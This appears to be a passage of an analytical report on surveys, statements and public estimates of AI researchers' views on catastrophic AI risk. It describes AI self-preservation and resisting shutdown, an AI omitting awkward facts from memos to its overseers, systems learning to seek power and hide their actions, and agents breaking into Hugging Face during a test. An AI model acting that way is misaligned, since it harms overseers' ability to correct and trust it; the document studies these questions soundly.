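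Their objection about framing is a good one, as Dietterich's was. The charge that probabilities hide disagreement is weaker, because AI Impacts published the whole spread of answers. The open question also leaves out information, because it doesn't record what a person would have put second.

The team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as a potential superintelligence. This fits badly with the team's finding that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define AGI. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

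Researchers were also more optimistic about AI than the public was. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a British government survey of the general population.

### What researchers said when they heard the arguments

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers. Gates learned what they thought of the reasoning behind concerns about AI risk, which asking for a probability or a main worry doesn't show. Gates picked 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The largest group, 38, were PhD students.

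Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company. In the first, the owner tells the AI to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Programmers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics, so highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", which is dangerous. In the second, which Omohundro had made about a chess robot, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever someone shuts it down. It might therefore leave awkward facts out of its one-page memo to the humans who must approve its work.

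| Argument | Gave an answer | Called it valid at some point | Never called it valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will miss its designers' intentions, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 (58%) | 40 |
| AI will have reason to resist shutdown, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 (60%) | 36 |

This way of counting favours agreement. In the first discussion, 58 people called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 gave both answers. Of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both. One person sorted most of the answers, and Gates sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to annoy the interviewee. Interviewees may also find it harder to dismiss an argument when the person who has just explained it is waiting for a reply.

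The objections are more informative than the totals. Some people expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or testers to catch it before release. Others said that nobody would give a system an objective that produced such behaviour, or that people also have conflicting goals and society copes. Seventeen said that misuse was the bigger problem. These objections address the actual argument, unlike several of the remarks about sentience that newspapers collected in 2015.

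Although 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people want. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment thought the argument for it was valid. This supports Krueger and Tallinn's earlier claim that many researchers had never come across the early advocates' case, and so had not rejected it.

### Familiarity and concern

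In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how strongly this ignorance is associated with a lack of concern. He emailed about 1,090 people. Most were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included roughly 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in. The 111 people who filled in his questionnaire had training or experience in machine learning. About two thirds of them were academics and 9% were safety researchers.

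He found two outlooks. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same distinction in 2012. But the same correlations would appear if opinion ran smoothly from one extreme to the other with most people in between, so they do not prove that researchers fall into two camps. On most of these statements, the average answer was close to neutral.

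While 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher might think that public discussion exaggerates the risks but that someone competent should look into them anyway, which is close to what LeCun said in 2015.

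Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from the safety literature. The table gives the share who said they knew each one well or fairly well.

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue what people want | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% |
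| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it. Specialist vocabulary is also a demanding test, since more than 40% of the same respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Whether or not they knew the technical term, 51% of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI.

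Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

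Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That is possible, but his correlation would look the same if concern led people to read the research, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the worry silly. A third factor could also produce both knowledge and concern. For example, someone who expects AGI within ten years may for that reason read the literature and fear the result. Safety researchers learn the terms as part of the job, and the few in the sample knew the vocabulary and were extremely concerned, so they probably account for some of the correlation.

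An experiment can distinguish between these explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: Russell's account of the alignment problem, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. He then asked the same questions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each reading, and a few minutes with an excerpt is limited exposure to an argument.

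A long conversation may have a larger effect. When Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and interviewees may have overstated their change of mind to please Gates. The two studies make it plausible that learning the arguments raises concern somewhat, but neither establishes it.

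Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed several hundred researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked each person for their own opinions and for a guess at how others would answer. About 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who put the chance at 2% could have agreed, and a nuclear war might leave most people alive, so the result can't be read as a probability of extinction.

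Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were often badly wrong. For instance, they greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods would solve the field's important problems. This is some reason to distrust claims about what the profession thinks, whether from Russell reporting what senior colleagues had told him privately or from sceptics who were sure that real researchers were not worried.

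### Forecasters and safety leaders

AI researchers have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts questions to a standing panel of AI experts, to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

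The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It asked experts how likely AI was to cause one in two scenarios. In the first, progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the second, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

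People who work on extinction risk gave higher estimates in February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question did not mention AI. Among the 59 attendees who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

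| Group | Outcome | Assumption | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
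| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Anything causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Rapid progress | 2100 | 15% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | None | 2100 | 25% |

The two figures of 10% do not confirm each other, because they measure different things. The panel's question includes disasters that most of humanity would survive but excludes a future in which machines take control without killing anyone, and its 10% applies only if progress is rapid. An expert who is unsure how fast AI will advance should give a lower figure. Still, even the panel's slow case implies a 1 in 50 chance that hundreds of millions of people will die, so some people who have tried to forecast carefully also fear an AI catastrophe.

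The summit's 25% mainly reflects who was invited. Nobody there gave less than 5%, which was the median in AI Impacts' surveys for years. Of the 59 attendees, 43 thought their community should put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average the attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over. The organisers asked about changes from current spending, so these answers may reflect which risk the attendees thought was neglected more than which they feared. Even so, the group most committed to AI risk was strongly concerned about what people will do with AI.

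The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about this event, whereas UCL's researchers were more optimistic than the public when they weighed all of AI's benefits against all of its risks. These findings are compatible, because people can expect a serious accident from a technology and still think it worth having.

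### Support for slowing down

Questions about the pace of AI development have produced very different headlines. The UCL team asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been content with the current speed rather than wanting slower progress. Later in 2024, AI Impacts offered a choice of slower, current and faster rates, and about a third of respondents chose slower and about a third chose faster.

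The news site Cybernews ran another survey between 1 and 9 October 2026. Its 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, some of them preprints without peer review. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, 43.7% of respondents came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, and their research subjects ranged from alignment to autonomous systems. Cybernews asked them about the pace of frontier AI, the most advanced models in development. The options included slowing down, pausing temporarily and keeping the current pace.

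Slowing down had the support of 39.2% of respondents, a temporary pause 15.7% and the current pace 25.5%, so 54.9% favoured slowing or pausing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) is almost certainly based on this survey. It reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Stopping" is too strong if it refers to a pause that respondents understood to be temporary.

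The percentages correspond to 56 people out of 102. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from the whole profession, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Neither Playtech nor the French magazine Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports how many people Cybernews invited. Alliancy connects the results with the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Opinion may well have changed since AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, but comparing the two surveys cannot establish that it did, because 1,580 people in the earlier one chose a rate for AI in general, while about a hundred in this one judged frontier models.

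The same respondents most often chose misuse by people as the biggest risk of the next ten years (37.9%), followed by structural effects such as concentrated power (28.2%) and misaligned AI (20.4%). Yet more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. At least a fifth of the sample must have given such an estimate while choosing a risk other than misaligned AI, though some of them may have expected the catastrophe to come through misuse. Nearly half (48.5%) thought AI's long-term effect on humanity would be good.

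### What depends on the question

Two findings recur across the different methods. Researchers who can choose between dangers rank human misuse above AI escaping control, as they did in the UCL, AI Impacts and Cybernews studies. When asked directly about a catastrophe or given the argument for one, a third or more of researchers treat it as a serious possibility. This was true of Gates's interviewees in 2022, before chatbots made the subject popular, and of Cybernews's respondents four years later.

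How worried the field appears depends much more on the wording. A reporter could write that 3% of AI researchers fear extinction or that 77% think their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, and cite a real survey for either. Both figures are compatible with the first grade of endorsement, that AI risk deserves research. The second grade requires people to rank AI risk against other problems, so a high probability isn't enough, and most researchers who did so ranked something else first. Results for the third grade depend on whether people compare a slower pace with today's or with the fastest possible one.

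Most of the people invited to take the UCL, Field and AI Impacts surveys never replied, so all three may be missing the same kind of researcher. That makes the agreement between them less reassuring.

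## Signed statements and official expert reports since 2023

Surveys give percentages without names. With a signed statement, anyone can check who supported which words, but nobody knows how many people read the same words and declined. Four statements drew prominent AI researchers between March 2023 and July 2026, and they ask for quite different things:

| Statement | What it asserts | What it asks for | Grade |
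|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Powerful AI could bring propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Third, if AI risk was the signer's reason |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | AI could cause human extinction | Global priority for reducing that risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Second |
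| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence raises concerns from lost freedom to extinction | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Third, with the same condition |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated research could push AI beyond human understanding or control | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace | Second |

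### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, released the pause letter within two weeks of the launch of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and eventually so did more than 30,000 others. An early version of the list of signatories included LeCun, who had not signed and said he disagreed with the premise.

The letter asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate all the jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Someone worried only about propaganda had reason enough to sign. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the first hundred signers about their motives. Relatively few of those who responded were worried about a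 looming threat to humanity. The letter is therefore clearer evidence of support for a slowdown than of belief in AI risk.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, removed that ambiguity with a one-sentence statement about extinction. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Legg signed it. According to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. A researcher who cared only about propaganda or software failures had no reason to sign, which makes the statement much better evidence of endorsement than the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles. But it gave no probability and named no policy, so a person who put the risk at 1% could sign honestly, and a chief executive could sign and continue building AI.

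### From a ban to a brake

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence went further in October 2025 by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with many people from outside AI, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of the three companies did not sign. The ban would not cover other AI, so someone could support it and still want ordinary AI products to improve quickly.

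The ban's first condition for building superintelligence is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, so continued disagreement among experts would be a reason not to build it. This reverses Karnofsky's argument from 2011 and 2012, when he treated the lack of expert support as a reason not to fund work on AI risk.

In July 2026 employees of the AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It added that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and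 the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By the next day the list had passed 1,200 names, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Some newspapers exaggerated the request. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said it urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, and Down To Earth also described it as a call for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more accurate. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if they had to, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the text belongs in the second grade.

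Some signers went further than the text they had all signed, and others did not go as far. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, which is endorsement of the third grade. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

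In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the vague wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. He also reproduced criticism from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the wording too soft. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test and hack a company, or machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred the signers to admit that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. But his version leaves out the experts who think the chance is close to zero.

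### How many did not sign

"Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because outsiders can estimate how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask counted signatures on the evening of 28 July, the day it appeared, and divided them by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi gives his results:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
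| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4% |

The other 96% did not necessarily refuse. Many were presumably salespeople, lawyers or others who don't do research, and some may not have heard of the statement on its first day. Others may have disliked publicity, doubted the danger, or agreed with Soares that the text was too weak. Trask's figures don't distinguish these groups, and no comparable count exists for the statements open to the whole profession.

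The gap between companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may worry more, but employees at either company were hardly defying management by signing. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and the company supported the statement publicly. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI also responded favourably, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress.

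Two other statements from 2026 should not count as endorsements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) aims to keep humans in charge of AI, but its supporting organisations include trade unions, religious bodies and parents' groups, whose support is not evidence of what AI researchers think. More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed the other statement, which the law firm CMS summarised under the title *'We Must Act Now'* (2026), but they were warning about the economy.

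### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, must describe what is known and where experts differ, whereas open letters are worded to attract signatures. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Hinton and Narayanan, who disagree about nearly everything discussed here, both advised on the first edition.

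The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the first edition, some experts think this is implausible, some think it is likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition still found experts divided about the likelihood, but it concluded that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

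The report is good evidence that loss of control is a recognised scientific question, which early advocates could not have shown in 2012. But it is poor evidence of how many experts fear it, because the contributors did not vote and governments and organisers did not pick them at random. Bengio, the chair, had also signed both 2023 statements and the call for a ban, so a sceptic might suspect that he influenced the report's emphasis. The conclusion about present systems counts against that suspicion, since an alarmist would have had little reason to include it.

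The second edition also came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident was not a permanent loss of control, but in lectures published that November in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Two of the main steps were missing, since the agents did not treat people as obstacles or want to take over completely.

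### The public estimates of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, rather than on safety research. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his announcement. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which puts him in the third grade.

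Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He agreed with the International AI Safety Report that the risk from present models was low, but he feared AI systems that improve themselves.

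Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's next decade runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article combines the two, reporting a chance of more than 10% "this decade". Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press, which is the same kind of hearsay that Russell offered in 2015. Hubinger's "we" shows that at least one colleague agreed with him, but it is unknown how many others did.

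Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that prominent figures backed Coxon, and quoted Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit the day before making his statement. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano argued that if AI takes over AI research completely, it could make more progress in algorithms in six months than people have made in nearly a decade, and that training by reward might teach systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. In his November lectures, Christiano said people should probably slow down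 now.

According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August, four weeks before Coxon resigned, that the probability of doom was between 10% and 20%, and then said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

| Person | Outcome | Condition or deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton | "Doom" | None given | 10–20% |
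| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | If people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | None given | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

These five estimates measure different things. Christiano's 50% assumes that people will be less careful than he hopes, so it is not a forecast, though he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation. The warnings are better evidence that several people who know the technology well consider the danger large enough to warn about it under their own names than they are of any particular probability.

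Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and try to do, then published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

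Palisade acknowledged that twelve interviews cannot show what the staff of these companies think. According to a summary by SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and safety teams were over-represented. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and released 12 so far. It also said it broadly agreed with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who went on to lead Palisade.

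### Researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think the danger is remote or negligible. LeCun responded to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement by saying that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a design for even dog-level AI. According to Scribner, LeCun's more recent view is that any estimate of doom is a wild guess, but that doom is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust.

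LeCun's point about designs is still a reasonable objection to detailed plans for controlling superintelligence, since the eventual system may work quite differently. It is a weaker reason to put off all work on control, because OpenAI's agents did not need a dog's understanding of the physical world to break into another company.

Ng said in 2023 that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction. He wanted AI to develop faster because he expected it to help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids. That benefit would be a reason not to slow AI down, but Ng's conclusion follows only if AI removes more danger than it adds, which is the point in dispute.

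"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, appears in the first footnote of the pause letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied to the letter within days. They objected mainly to its choice of subject, which they said distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including marks to identify AI-generated media. They also called the imagined apocalypse a fantasy, so they probably thought the danger small as well, but their complaint doesn't depend on that. A person could believe AI risk is real and still think it takes attention away from people AI is harming now.

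Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out the public's other worries. The experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money, which may be what the four authors had in mind.

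Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly, so society will have decades to adjust, as it did with electricity. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They would still prepare for it by making society more resilient, for example with better cybersecurity, which also helps against misuse. They worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

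Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events and no tested theory to calculate with. Hinton conceded much of this in his remark about wild guesses. The main difficulty for their argument about slow adoption is that AI companies adopt their own systems very quickly, and if those systems can do AI research, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not hold the companies back. Christiano's argument starts from this same point.

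### The charge of promotion

Many people suspect that the companies talk about extinction to sell their products, since a machine that could destroy the world sounds impressive. In 2023 Ng more specifically accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times attributed a charge like Ng's to cynics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, mentions another suspicion, that industry leaders want to slow a race that has become too expensive. The critics disagree about the companies' motive. The companies may have all three motives, but an explanation that fits any statement a company might make is hard to test.

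Katja Grace answered the strongest version of the charge, that chief executives invented the idea of AI risk. She had been arguing about it with people who worried about it since 2009, when there were about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Her first survey also recorded concern among researchers in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

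Grace's chronology shows that AI companies did not invent the concern about AI risk. This doesn't depend on her memory, because Good's paper dates from 1965 and GiveWell's files from 2010 to 2012 contain the whole argument in detail. The chronology doesn't establish the companies' present motives, since a company can use an old and sincere idea as advertising. Some of the founders also came from the circle Grace describes, so the early history and the companies are not independent.

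The companies' conduct is ambiguous too. Critics ask why people who fear extinction would keep building. Down To Earth lists three answers: the benefits may outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, and a company that stops will lose to a rival. These answers show that people can sincerely fear extinction and keep building, but they would also be convenient for someone who was not afraid. Coxon believed that his colleagues at Anthropic were sincere and trapped in a race with rivals. According to SMARTmania, however, Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

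Evidence from people outside the companies is more useful. If the fear were mainly a marketing campaign, industry researchers should express it more often than academics. In the UCL survey, the two groups named existential risk as their main worry about equally often. Bengio and Russell, who work for none of these companies, signed both 2023 statements and the call for a ban. Academics can also gain attention and grants from a frightening subject, however. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, told viewers of her Palisade interview to distrust what she said because the laboratory pays her. Her advice applies equally to company researchers who say the danger is small.

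## Why some researchers and funders changed their minds and others did not

A few prominent people have written at length about why they came to take AI risk seriously, and others who know the argument just as well have explained why they still reject it. These accounts give people's reasons, which percentages and signatures don't. They are also dated, so readers can check whether a supposed cause came before the change of mind. But they are poor evidence about the whole field, because famous people who announce a change of mind are not a random sample, and people looking back may remember events as tidier than they were.

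### Russell, before the breakthroughs

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, had a section near the end titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping control of AI, Russell recalls that the section raised the question without settling it. By 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released, he had by his own account become convinced that it was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

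His reason was that researchers in his field judged a machine's intelligence by how well it achieved a fixed objective, so ordinary progress made the old problem of a badly chosen objective worse.

Russell proposed building machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose such a robot is about to act and its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot can take this as evidence that the action would be bad by the owner's standards, which it is trying to meet, so it has a reason to let her press the switch. A robot certain of its objective has no such reason. The argument works only while the robot stays uncertain and the owner's choices are reasonably sensible.

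In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years for a research centre under Russell. Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described him as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research in recent years. Russell dates his change of mind to three years before the grant, so the grant can't have caused it.

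### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Karnofsky explained his change of mind more fully than anyone else, though it doesn't count as an expert endorsement because he is not an AI researcher. His reasons are mostly about expert opinion. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He gave the details in Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

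When Holden Karnofsky wrote his critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, he assumed that any topic this important would have its own experts. He thought that if those experts ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. His best guess was that these counterarguments resembled his own distinction between tools and agents.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in AI risk or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book drew a lot of praise, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment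 problem". Karnofsky read the book's critics and found that none of them used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that AI researchers were not holding back strong counterarguments.

He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an agent easier to build than a tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Both points made the safe, transparent planner he had described to Tallinn less plausible. He concluded that no academic field could be considered the main source of expertise on AI risk.

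One strength of his reasoning is that he had made a prediction about AI researchers and accepted that it had proved wrong. But much of his evidence came from friends. Over the same years, he had also grown closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members already believed in AI risk. He listed this among his reasons for changing his mind, and said he was not certain he had been right to do so.

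In May 2016, GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy published Holden Karnofsky's case for making AI risk a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years as much as the industrial revolution had. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work. He had once believed that future AI would be too different from existing systems for early technical work to help. He gave up that view partly because AI might come soon and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. He later joined Anthropic, where, according to Clearer Thinking, he has worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need.

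### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton accepted that superhuman AI would be dangerous long before he warned anyone to prepare for it. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he didn't expect such machines before 2070. He doubted that people could control them, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Asked why he kept working on AI, he said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In May 2023, as he left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. He soon estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

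Hinton changed his mind partly because chatbots impressed him and partly because he had come to think that digital computers have an advantage over brains. He had reached this view while looking for ways of computing that were closer to the brain's. Two copies of a neural network can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People have to explain things to each other instead, because no two brains have the same wiring. After leaving Google, Hinton spent much of his time warning about AI, and he used the attention from his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics to repeat the warning.

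Yoshua Bengio publicly reassured people about AI for years. He told Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* in an interview that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" of AI. In January 2016, Malik (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, recommended the interview as "much needed sanity". Bengio knew the opposing case. Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, asked him about the Asilomar conference, and Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out.

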